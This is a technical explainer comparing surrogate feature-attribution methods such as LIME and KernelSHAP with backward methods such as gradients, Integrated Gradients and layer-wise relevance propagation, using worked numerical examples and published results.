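# How surrogate and backward-propagation attribution methods compare across models and inputs

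## Feature attribution and the two ways to compute it

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. For an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels or patches of pixels. For a language model, they are words or fragments of words, and for a credit model, they are the columns of an application form. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes users such as a doctor who wants to know which part of a scan led a network to its recommendation, or a developer looking for a bug. The scores describe the model, and only indirectly the world. If temperature gets a high score in a model that predicts pump failures, then temperature affected the prediction, but the pump may be failing for some other reason.

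Most of the well-known feature attribution methods date from 2013 to 2017, and they fall into two broad families. Surrogate methods run the model on altered copies of the input and fit a simple model to the outputs, without using the original model's internals. Backward-propagation methods pass a signal back through the network, from the output to the input. Methods from the two families can give quite different scores for the same prediction.

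### Models, baselines and masks

Feature attribution treats a model as a function f that takes an input x with d features, x₁ to x_d, and returns one number, f(x). A classifier with many classes returns a score for each, so the user has to pick one class and explain its score. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the raw score, before the network converts it into a probability. Other work explains the probability itself, and this choice can change the attribution. The attribution is a list of d numbers, φ₁ to φ_d. A positive φᵢ means that feature i raised the output, and a negative φᵢ means that it lowered the output.

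Sundararajan and colleagues argue that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. An attribution therefore needs a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of the features. For object recognition, they suggest a black image. For text sentiment, *The Explanation Game* (2019) mentions an empty string. A baseline can also be a distribution of inputs, such as a sample of the training data, over which the method averages. None of these is neutral in every case. With a black baseline, for example, many methods give an image's black pixels no credit, however much the model relies on them.

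A mask is a list of zeros and ones that marks which features keep their value and which are replaced by the baseline. With three features, the mask (1, 0, 1) keeps the first and third and replaces the second. Masks make it easy to create altered inputs, but some of these are unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with grey squares on it or a patient with one person's blood pressure and another's age. These are called off-distribution inputs. The model still returns a number for them, but that number may reveal little about how the model behaves on ordinary inputs.

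Attribution scores come from two kinds of computation. A forward pass computes the output from the input. A backward pass runs from the output to the input and computes either gradients or relevance. The gradient for a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly. Relevance is credit that a fixed rule passes back from layer to layer. Someone with only query access can send inputs and read outputs, but cannot see the weights, gradients or activations (the intermediate values inside the network).

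### A sentence and a table of sensor readings

Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022), in *ferret*, a software library for comparing attribution methods on text classifiers, work through the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!". Their model is a multilingual network fine-tuned for sentiment. Its printed output gives a probability of 0.92 to "positive", so it seems to have missed the joke. (Their prose describes the error the other way round, but the printed probabilities are clear enough.) Three of the methods they ran gave these scores for the positive class:

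| Token | SHAP | LIME | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.35 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| movie | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.17 |
| for | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| a | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| great | 0.35 | −0.24 | 0.14 |
| nap | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| ! | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The SHAP values add up to 0.98, more than the 0.92 probability they explain, so they can be used to compare tokens but not as shares of that probability. SHAP assigns most of the weight, 0.70 of the 0.98, to the two uses of "great". LIME counts the second "great" as evidence against a positive verdict, and the gradient is largest for "nap". SHAP and LIME both query the model, while the gradient comes from a backward pass, yet SHAP and LIME disagree with each other at least as much as either disagrees with the gradient. This example is only one sentence, but it shows that methods in the same family can disagree.

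Tables of numbers raise a different problem. In an invented example, a pump has a temperature sensor and a vibration sensor, each read at three times. The model computes a risk score by adding 0.01 times each temperature reading and 0.1 times the latest vibration reading. The baseline is normal running, with readings of 60 °C and 2 mm/s at all three times. Each cell below gives a reading, with its attribution in brackets.

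| | 10:00 | 11:00 | 12:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 60 (0) | 70 (+0.1) | 80 (+0.2) |
| Vibration (mm/s) | 2 (0) | 2 (0) | 5 (+0.3) |

The risk score is 2.6, compared with 2.0 at the baseline, and the six attributions add up to the difference of 0.6. The model is a weighted sum, so each reading's attribution is its weight times its distance from the baseline. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derives the same formula for linear models with independent features and average values as the baseline.

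Adding up the cells' scores by row gives temperature and vibration 0.3 each, while adding them by column gives 12:00 0.5 of the 0.6 total. The user chooses whether a feature is a single reading, a sensor or a moment, and that choice determines which of these results they see. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes methods that define features differently. One blanks out a moving window a tenth as long as the series and tracks how the predicted probability changes; another treats both the rows and the columns of the grid as features. If the model is not a weighted sum, the score of a whole row may not equal the sum of its cells' scores.

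### What each family needs from the model

An approximation method only needs to query the model and read its outputs, so it works the same way on a neural network, a large ensemble of decision trees or a model hosted on a remote server. It makes masked copies of the input, collects the model's outputs and fits a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original on those copies. The surrogate is usually a weighted sum of the zeros and ones in the mask, and each feature's coefficient is its score. LIME and KernelSHAP are the standard examples.

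A backward method needs access to the model's internal computation. It runs a forward pass, stores the activations, and then works back from the output through every layer. The simplest version uses the gradient as the attribution. Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT are more elaborate versions.

The two families differ in the model access they need and the procedure they use, but they can estimate the same quantity. For example, Lundberg and Lee propose both KernelSHAP, which fits a regression to queried outputs, and Deep SHAP, which estimates the same kind of score by passing multipliers back through a network. Readers therefore need to know which estimator produced a result "for SHAP" before they can draw conclusions about either family from it.

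### The awkward place of perturbation methods

A perturbation method alters the input and scores features by the change in the output, without necessarily fitting a surrogate. The plainest is occlusion: cover a patch of the image with a grey square, run the model again, and take the drop in the output as the patch's score. This needs only query access, just as LIME does. (There are exceptions. Zhao and colleagues include a variant that erases cells in the hidden layers, for which one obviously has to get inside the network.)

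So perturbation methods need the same access to the model as approximation methods, but they can skip the step that defines that family. Zhao and colleagues put them in a separate category alongside backpropagation and approximation. But Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, group occlusion, LIME and SHAP in a single class of 26 methods that simulate removing features. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, use three categories with much the same names as those in the 2023 survey, but put SHAP in a different one.

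| Work | Occlusion | LIME | KernelSHAP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | perturbation | approximation | approximation | backpropagation |
| Covert and colleagues | removal-based | removal-based | removal-based | not included |
| Zhang and colleagues | perturbation | linear approximation | perturbation | gradient |
| Sarpong and Commey | perturbation | perturbation | Shapley | path-based |

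Covert and colleagues criticise the usual categories as "loose collections of approaches that seldom share a precise mechanism", and they are probably right about the mechanism. Their framework defines a method by three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to examine, and how to summarise each feature's influence. Occlusion and LIME could remove features in the same way and differ only in the summary, since occlusion removes one feature or patch at a time while LIME fits an additive model to many combinations.

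For judging surrogates, however, the three-way division is more useful because it separates methods that fit a surrogate from those that don't. If a benchmark finds that perturbation methods beat gradient methods, the winner may be occlusion, which fits no surrogate, or KernelSHAP, which fits a regression, depending on how the benchmark labels its methods. Readers can tell which only by checking the list of methods tested. A good result for occlusion is evidence that querying the model can be enough, but it does little to show that fitting a surrogate is worthwhile.

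### The Shapley value and three properties

Several methods in both families aim at, or approximate, one quantity from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In feature attribution the features are the players and the output is the payoff. Start with every feature absent and add them one at a time, in some order. The change in the output when feature i arrives is its marginal contribution for that order. The Shapley value is the average of this marginal contribution over all possible orders:

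φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here N is the set of all d features, and S runs through every subset that leaves out feature i. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. With a single baseline, this is f evaluated at the masked input. The features can be ordered in d! ways, and the fraction is the share of those orders in which the features in S, and no others, come before i.

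Sarpong and Commey use the product f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ as their running example, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). If x₁ is changed to its input value first, the output stays at 0, and changing x₂ then raises it to 1. In the opposite order, changing x₁ raises the output. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature ½. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, x₁ already has its input value, so it gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. Both results are correct because they compare the input with different baselines.

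Shapley values also depend on what "absent" means. One can fill in a missing feature from the baseline distribution regardless of the other features, or with values that are plausible given the features still present. The two methods are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent, so two researchers can compute correct Shapley values for the same prediction and get different numbers.

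Three properties come up constantly in debates about the two families. Completeness means that the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, as the pump's six scores did. Implementation invariance means that two networks computing the same function receive the same scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes such an attribution as "solely a function of the mathematical mapping". Faithfulness is how well the scores predict the model's response to changes in the input. A mathematical proof can settle whether a given method has either of the first two properties, but assessing faithfulness generally takes an experiment.

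One small function is useful for testing intuitions about all of this. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate it with a tiny network:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

The output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1). Either feature alone would produce this rise, so it is unclear how to divide the credit between them.

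### Where the families part

The most basic difference between the two families is which models they can handle. A decision tree has no useful gradient, and the owner of a commercial language model may not give access to its internals, but an approximation method only needs to query the model. Sequences are difficult for both families because a word or a reading depends on what came before it and an input may run to thousands of steps. Multivariate inputs are difficult because their features can be correlated, so replacing a pump's temperature without changing its pressure may describe a state the pump could never be in. Proponents of each family claim that it is more faithful, but a faithfulness test that masks features may itself depend on off-distribution inputs.

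The two methods also differ in how much compute they need. According to Zhang and colleagues, a gradient method needs one or a few forward and backward passes, while a perturbation method needs a number of altered inputs that grows at least in proportion to the number of features. This difference hardly matters for a table with ten columns, but it can decide the choice of method for an image with a million pixels.

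## The case for approximating the model from outside

*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) argues for keeping explanations separate from the models they explain. The usual alternative was to build a model simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. This can work well on small tables of data, but a short list of rules cannot judge the sentiment of a sentence accurately, because the vocabulary alone is too large. An explainer that only needs to query the model does not limit the model's complexity, so the model could be a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) or a type not yet invented.

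Ribeiro and his co-authors think this has practical benefits too. A team can replace its model without having to learn a new kind of explanation, and can compare a regression with a neural network on the same terms. The explanation can also use different features from the model. Many language models represent words as embeddings, lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, but the explainer can still score words. The paper's example is the sentence "This is not bad.", which the authors gave to a logistic regression on single words and to a recurrent neural network trained on sentence embeddings. The explanations of both are bar charts of the same words. For the recurrent network, "not" and "bad" both have positive scores, because only the combination made the verdict positive. (A reader who concluded that the network likes the word "bad" would be wrong, and the chart does nothing to prevent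 this.)

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the same authors' paper introducing LIME, provides the best evidence for the comparison argument. It compares two classifiers trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first scored 94.0% on held-out posts. The second, trained after removing many words that would not generalise, scored 88.6%. On web pages from outside the newsgroups, the second did better, scoring 69.0% to the first's 57.3%. The first did worse there because, as the explanations showed, it relied on words like "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, almost all of them atheist. Crowd workers without machine-learning expertise were good at picking the better classifier when they saw explanations of both side by side. They also did well with explanations from a simpler method that removes words one at a time, though less well than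 with LIME. So the experiment is strong evidence for looking at explanations, but weaker evidence for using surrogates in particular.

However, using one explainer for every model does not guarantee a neutral comparison. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) measured how well feature scores agree across models. With SHAP, the average correlation was 0.26 higher between two tree-based models than between a tree-based and a linear model. With LIME, on a smaller set of datasets, the gap was 0.08. The paper attributes the smaller gap to LIME's local linear fit, which makes different kinds of model look more alike. The label "SHAP" can also cover more than one estimator. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used a tree-specific algorithm for two forecasters of household electricity use and KernelSHAP for a third.

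### LIME step by step

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It explains one prediction in five steps:

1. Choose features that a person can understand. For text, these are the words present. For images, they are superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Draw random masks. LIME first picks how many features to keep and then which ones.
3. Query the model. LIME turns each mask back into an ordinary input by deleting the dropped words or greying out the dropped superpixels, and records the output.
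4. Weight each sample by its closeness to the original input.
5. Fit a sparse linear model. Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, selects K features, and least squares then sets their coefficients. These are the scores.

In symbols, the explanation ξ(x) is the surrogate g that solves

ξ(x) = argmin over g ∈ G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

where G is the set of surrogates under consideration, and L is the weighted error:

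L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) [ f(z) − g(z′) ]²

Here z′ is a mask and z is the altered input it produces. The weight πₓ(z) is exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ, the kernel width, controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(g) penalises complexity. In LIME's usual form, it is infinite for any surrogate with more than K features, so setting K to six limits a text explanation to at most six words.

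LIME's most important property is that it is local, so its simple model only has to match the complex one near one input, much as a straight line can match a short stretch of a curve. Earlier methods fitted one simple model to the whole of a complex one, and Ribeiro and colleagues consider the results either unreadable or too crude.

A surrogate also provides an estimate of its own error. LIME has both the model's output and the surrogate's prediction for every sampled mask, so it can measure how well they match. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that the match will sometimes be poor, for instance when the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. The choice of features can also rule out the right explanation. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of superpixels can explain that, because the tone belongs to the whole picture.

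"Why Should I Trust You?" tests whether LIME finds the right features by applying it to logistic regressions and decision trees trained to use at most ten features for any input. LIME recovered over 90% of these features on average. Removing features one at a time did substantially worse on the decision trees, because changing a single feature often left the output unchanged. This is evidence that fitting a surrogate is worth the trouble, although models this simple are an easy test.

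The function f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂) shows the same effect. At the input (1, 1), removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives both features a score of zero. A surrogate is also fitted to the output with both features removed. With a baseline of (0, 0), the function returns 0, 1, 1 and 1 for the masks (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). In an unweighted linear fit, each feature's coefficient is the average output with the feature minus the average output without it, or 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The intercept is 0.25. The fit predicts 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.25 for the full input, but the function returns 1.

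LIME's closeness weights change these numbers. If each removed feature halves a sample's weight, the scores fall to about 0.33 each and the intercept rises to 0.44. The total is then 1.11, which is closer to 1 but still above it.

### KernelSHAP and its weights

Lundberg and Lee object to this arbitrariness. LIME's creators chose the weights and the complexity penalty by intuition, and other choices would give other scores. Lundberg and Lee instead start from the form of the surrogate,

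g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_d z′_d

and ask which scores have three properties. Local accuracy requires the surrogate to match the model exactly at the input being explained. Missingness gives a score of zero to any feature that was absent to begin with. Consistency concerns two models: if a feature contributes at least as much in the second model as in the first, whatever other features are present, its score in the second must not be lower. For a given way of filling in absent features, only the Shapley values have all three properties.

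They then prove that LIME's own regression returns the Shapley values if one drops the complexity penalty and replaces the closeness weight with

π(z′) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |z′|) · |z′| · (d − |z′|) ]

where |z′| is the number of features the mask keeps, and C(d, |z′|) is the number of masks that keep that many. This regression is KernelSHAP.

The denominator is zero for the empty and full masks, so their weights are infinite and the fit must pass exactly through both points. This fixes φ₀ at the baseline output and makes the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). In practice, software imposes these two conditions as constraints.

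The remaining weights determine how to divide that total. Take four features, A, B, C and D, and ask how much more credit A should get than B. Masks that keep both or drop both have no bearing on this difference, so only masks that keep one and drop the other matter:

| Features kept | Weight of each mask | Masks that keep A and drop B | Their total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
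| 2 | 1/8 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |

Every mask size has the same total weight. In the regression, the difference between A's score and B's score is therefore the change in output from swapping A for B, averaged within each mask size and then across sizes. The Shapley value leads to the same calculation, because averaging over all orders of arrival also gives each size equal weight. The two methods agree on the difference between every pair of features and on the total, so they agree on every score. Lundberg and Lee give a shorter intuition, which is that a Shapley value is a difference of means and least squares estimates means.

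In the two-feature example, the constraints set φ₀ to 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ to 1. The two masks that keep only one feature have equal weight, and the model returns the same output for both, so each feature gets 0.5.

| Mask | Model | Unweighted fit | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |

KernelSHAP's attributions sum exactly to the prediction, but its error in the middle two rows is 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the unweighted fit, and its total squared error is twice as large. KernelSHAP is the better choice for dividing up a prediction, but there is less reason to use it to predict what happens when a feature is removed.

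Lundberg and Lee also compared the methods with human judgement. They described a sickness score that is 5 for a fever or a cough alone, 2 for both together and 0 for neither, and asked people to divide the credit when both were present. The answers agreed with SHAP much better than with LIME. This suggests that Shapley values match common ideas of fair division, but it is weak evidence about models too complicated for people to understand.

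### Surrogates trained once for all inputs

LIME and KernelSHAP fit a new surrogate for every prediction. Another option is to train one surrogate in advance and use it for every input. *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency* (Queen et al., 2023) introduces TimeX, a method that does this for time-series classifiers.

TimeX trains two networks together. The first takes a time series and assigns each sensor reading a probability of being kept, and these probabilities are the attribution. The second receives the series with the rest of the readings masked and is trained to reproduce the original model's behaviour. It starts as a copy of the original model's encoder, the part that turns an input into a list of internal numbers. Penalties during training discourage masks that keep too many readings or change abruptly from one moment to the next.

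The copy's predictions must be consistent with the original's, and so must the distances in its latent space, the space of those internal numbers. If the original model places two heartbeats close together, the copy should too, though not necessarily in the same position. TimeX is therefore a surrogate method that needs much more than query access, because it uses the encoder's weights to make the copy and the encoder's activations to train the copy. The surrogate is not a simple model either, and the mask is the part that people can read.

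TimeX deals with off-distribution inputs by feeding masked inputs to a copy of the model that was trained on them, whereas LIME feeds them to the original model. However, the mask shows which parts of the input the copy relies on, and the original model may rely on different ones.

On four synthetic datasets with known answers, TimeX beat all five rival methods in 10 of 12 comparisons. On heart recordings, where the task was to find the part of each beat that reveals an arrhythmia, it scored 0.47 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 0.42 for Integrated Gradients, the best of the rivals. Integrated Gradients did slightly better on precision alone. When Queen and colleagues trained TimeX to match only the predictions, the score fell to 0.37, and when they trained it to match only the latent distances, it fell to 0.16. So in this test TimeX needed information from inside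 the model, as well as its predictions, to beat Integrated Gradients, a backward method. The test is also valid only if an accurate classifier relies on the same part of the beat as a cardiologist would, which is plausible but not certain.

### Scores that change between runs

LIME draws its masks at random, so two runs on the same prediction can give different scores. KernelSHAP can do the same when there are too many masks to query them all. A plain gradient has no such problem. *Green LIME* (2025) calls instability the most frequent criticism of LIME, and there is good evidence that LIME is unstable. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on breast cancer data and found that only three features appeared consistently in the explanations.

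Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it weights samples by closeness. That looks too optimistic, but the size of the problem varies a lot. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Over 50 runs on each of two defendants, LIME consistently chose the same five features, including race and age. For images, *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 pictures and measured how closely the superpixel rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.889, but this covered only the ten superpixels with the largest average weights, which are presumably the easiest to rank.

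The main reply is that this is ordinary sampling error, which more samples will reduce. For one prediction of income from census data, *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) found that KernelSHAP's error was mostly variance between runs, with very little bias. The paper assumes that this variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, which it proves only for a closely related estimator. It also proposes querying every mask together with its opposite, which keeps the features the first mask drops. With such pairs, both bias and variance were close to zero after 256 samples. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that pairing helps and reports very accurate average estimates from 256 samples in another example. These are individual examples, and an input with many more features may need more samples.

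LIME's users have no general rule for how many samples are enough. *S-LIME* adds samples until a statistical test indicates that the selection of features is stable. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) mentions a remedy that needs no extra samples, which is to fix the random seed so that every run draws the same masks. That makes the scores repeatable but no more accurate, and could hide the instability from anyone who doesn't try a second seed. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that the best way to speed LIME up is to make fewer queries, which also makes its explanations less consistent. This trade-off is a problem when each query takes a lot of compute.

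Defenders can also point out that the noise is sometimes small compared with what the user wants to measure. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, the variance between repeated KernelSHAP runs on one model was 0.007, while the variance between different models was 0.145.

More samples will not correct a surrogate that is fitted to the wrong region. Zhang, Song and their co-authors also built artificial data in which a decision tree divides the inputs into six regions, each with its own three important features. Over 100 runs per region, LIME mostly found the features that divide the regions, and in several regions it largely missed the ones that mattered there. When they sampled from a neighbourhood a tenth as wide for one region, LIME recovered the right features, so the original errors were at least partly due to where it sampled.

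### Scores that depend on what replaces a missing feature

The second objection is that Shapley values are unique only for a given way of filling in absent features. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) argues that this choice can change the scores qualitatively as well as in size.

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) gives an example in which a model adds four numbers, here 1, 2, 3 and 4. If zeros replace the absent features, the scores equal the inputs. If the replacements come from 100 random rows with values between 0 and 10, the starting point is 20.36 and all four scores are negative, from −0.93 to −3.85. In both cases, the starting point plus the scores equals the model's output of 10. The scores are negative in the second case because each input is below the average of the random rows.

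Defenders reply that the second set of scores is a correct answer to a different question. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) says that Shapley values explain a prediction in contrast to a background distribution, so nobody can interpret them without knowing the background. A score of −3.85 means that this value lowered the output compared with these 100 rows, which is true. This is a good answer, but it leaves the user to work out which background is appropriate. In the example, zero was obviously the right replacement only because the model was obviously a sum. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attribution.

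Using a distribution as the baseline, which *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes as common practice, avoids relying on one arbitrary row, but the user still has to choose the distribution. It adds another source of randomness if the software samples the data. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) cites earlier work in which explanations became more stable as the background sample grew from 100 to 1,000 rows. A larger sample gives a better estimate for the chosen distribution, but does not establish that the distribution was the right choice.

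The objection also applies beyond surrogates, since Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT need a baseline too, and Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions. The way surrogates use the baseline is more specific to them. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes how KernelSHAP splices parts of the explained row into background rows, how LIME alters each feature independently, and how either can produce off-distribution inputs.

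The choice of background data should depend on the question. Comparing a rejected loan application with all applications shows what was unusual about it, while comparing it with only the accepted ones shows what set it apart from them. Income might be the top feature in one comparison and hardly matter in the other.

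## The case for propagating backward through the network

Surrogate methods estimate how a model works from its outputs. Anyone who has a neural network's weights can instead inspect the whole calculation, which is a long series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear functions. Proponents of backward methods therefore argue for tracing that calculation directly instead of fitting a surrogate. Tracing avoids LIME's variation between runs and the risk that a surrogate fits badly, and one backward pass scores every feature.

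Sundararajan and colleagues object that if the model's output is flat around an input, LIME's samples may all land on the flat part, and the fit will assign no importance to any feature. They also object that an image has so many pixels that LIME would need a huge number of samples. Scoring superpixels instead avoids this problem but gives less detail.

### The gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but very close to a particular image x₀ it behaves almost as if it were:

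f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ), with wᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ at x₀

The gradient therefore takes the place of the weights. Software computes it with the chain rule. It first finds how fast the output changes with the values in the last layer, multiplies by how fast those values change with the layer before, and continues down to the pixels. Each layer's result is reused for all the layers below it, so one pass is enough. Training a network uses the same procedure, so every deep-learning library already includes it.

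Simonyan and his co-authors drew each map by taking the absolute value of each gradient and, for colour images, keeping the largest of the three channels. They then used the maps in a competition to draw boxes around objects. A colour-segmentation algorithm worked out the object's outline from the pixels with the highest and lowest values on the map. Their network, trained only on image labels, had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner and 50.0% for their own entry from the previous year, both of which were trained on boxes. So the gradient contains information about where the object is. The segmentation also contributed to the result, though, and finding the object does not prove that the network relied on it.

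### Sensitivity and attribution

The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a feature, not how much of the output the feature accounts for. In the pump example, all three temperature readings have a gradient of 0.01 per degree. But the 10:00 reading was at its normal 60 °C and added nothing to the risk, while the 12:00 reading added 0.2.

The simplest way to get from one to the other is to multiply the gradient by the input:

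φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, gradient times input is the weight times the value, which *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* takes as the obvious measure of a feature's contribution. For the pump, it gives 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 to the temperature readings and 0.5 to the last vibration reading. These add up to the whole risk score of 2.6, not to the 0.6 by which it exceeds the score for normal running. As Shrikumar and colleagues point out, gradient times input implicitly compares the input with a baseline of all zeros. That baseline is sensible for a white digit on a black background, or for data with the mean subtracted. For the pump, it means comparing it with a machine that is at freezing point and not vibrating.

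Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that are a standard example of chaos. Sensitivity scores had correlations of −0.08 to 0.02 with scores from gradient times input and related methods. When the researchers ignored the signs, the correlation rose to at most 0.35. Anyone who read the gradients as shares of this network's forecast would have been badly wrong, often about the direction of an input's contribution as well as its size.

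Multiplying the gradient by the input does not help with f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂). At (1, 1) the sum is 2, so the output stays at 1 if either feature changes slightly. Both gradients are therefore 0, and so are both products. This problem is called saturation. The features have already raised the output to its maximum, so the gradients no longer reflect their contribution.

Sundararajan and colleagues consider this disqualifying. They require that when an input and baseline differ in only one feature but produce different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. They call this requirement Sensitivity, which can be confusing because the gradient, the standard measure of sensitivity, fails it.

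### Integrated Gradients

Their solution is to look at gradients all the way from the baseline x′ to the input x:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along this line, and the method multiplies it by the feature's change from baseline to input.

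In the two-feature example, the line passes through the points (α, α), where the output is min(1, 2α). Each feature's gradient is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 afterwards, so its average is 0.5. Each feature moves by 1, so its score is also 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, as completeness requires.

In practice, software adds up the gradients at evenly spaced points on the line. With five points, at α = 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1, each feature scores 0.4, and the total of 0.8 is too small. With 25 points, each scores 0.48. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the total against f(x) − f(x′) and adding points if the gap is too large. They usually needed between 20 and 300 points to get within 5%, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. LIME's users have no equally simple test of whether they have taken enough samples. However, the check only concerns the total, so it can't show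 that the baseline was good or that the total is divided correctly between features.

Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input. Any smooth path between them would give complete scores, because the changes along the path must add up to the total change. But the straight line is the only single path that always gives two features equal scores when they have interchangeable roles and equal values. An average over several paths can also do this. The Shapley value, for example, averages over one path for each order of adding the features. For min(x₁, x₂), with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ the whole output of 1 because x₁ is always the smaller of the two, while the Shapley value gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

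They also argued that path methods are the only ones to satisfy a short list of axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* notes that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it gives four other sets of axioms that only Integrated Gradients satisfies within a class of baseline methods. These results fix the mathematical problem, but someone who doubts one of the axioms still has no reason to accept the method.

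In the 2017 paper's most persuasive example, the method gave identical scores to several atoms in a molecule even though they were bonded to different neighbours. These scores led Sundararajan and his co-authors to a flaw in the network's design. The network never fully combined information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so it could not tell these atoms apart. A query-based method might have found the same flaw.

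### Layer-wise relevance propagation

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to divide up the output score. LRP treats the score as relevance, shares it among the neurons in the layer below, and repeats this until it reaches the input. *What is relevant in a text document?* states the governing principle of conservation, that the relevance in every layer should add up to the output score.

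The basic rule shares out each neuron's relevance in proportion to what it received. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and its connection to neuron j has weight wᵢⱼ, it contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to neuron j. Its relevance is then

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ] × Rⱼ

This goes wrong when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because the denominator is then close to zero and the shares become enormous. The epsilon rule adds a stabiliser ε with the same sign as the denominator:

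Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + ε · sign(Σₖ zₖⱼ)) ] × Rⱼ

The gamma rule favours positive contributions by replacing each weight wᵢⱼ with wᵢⱼ + γ · max(0, wᵢⱼ). The α1β0 rule passes relevance only through positive contributions.

Suppose that a neuron with relevance 1 receives contributions of +3 and −2 from two active neurons:

| Rule | Share of the +3 | Share of the −2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −2 | 1 |
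| Epsilon, with ε = 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Gamma, with γ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| α1β0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The epsilon rule conserves relevance only approximately. It loses half of it here, though a smaller ε would lose less. The α1β0 rule conserves all of it but does not show that one input counted against the result.

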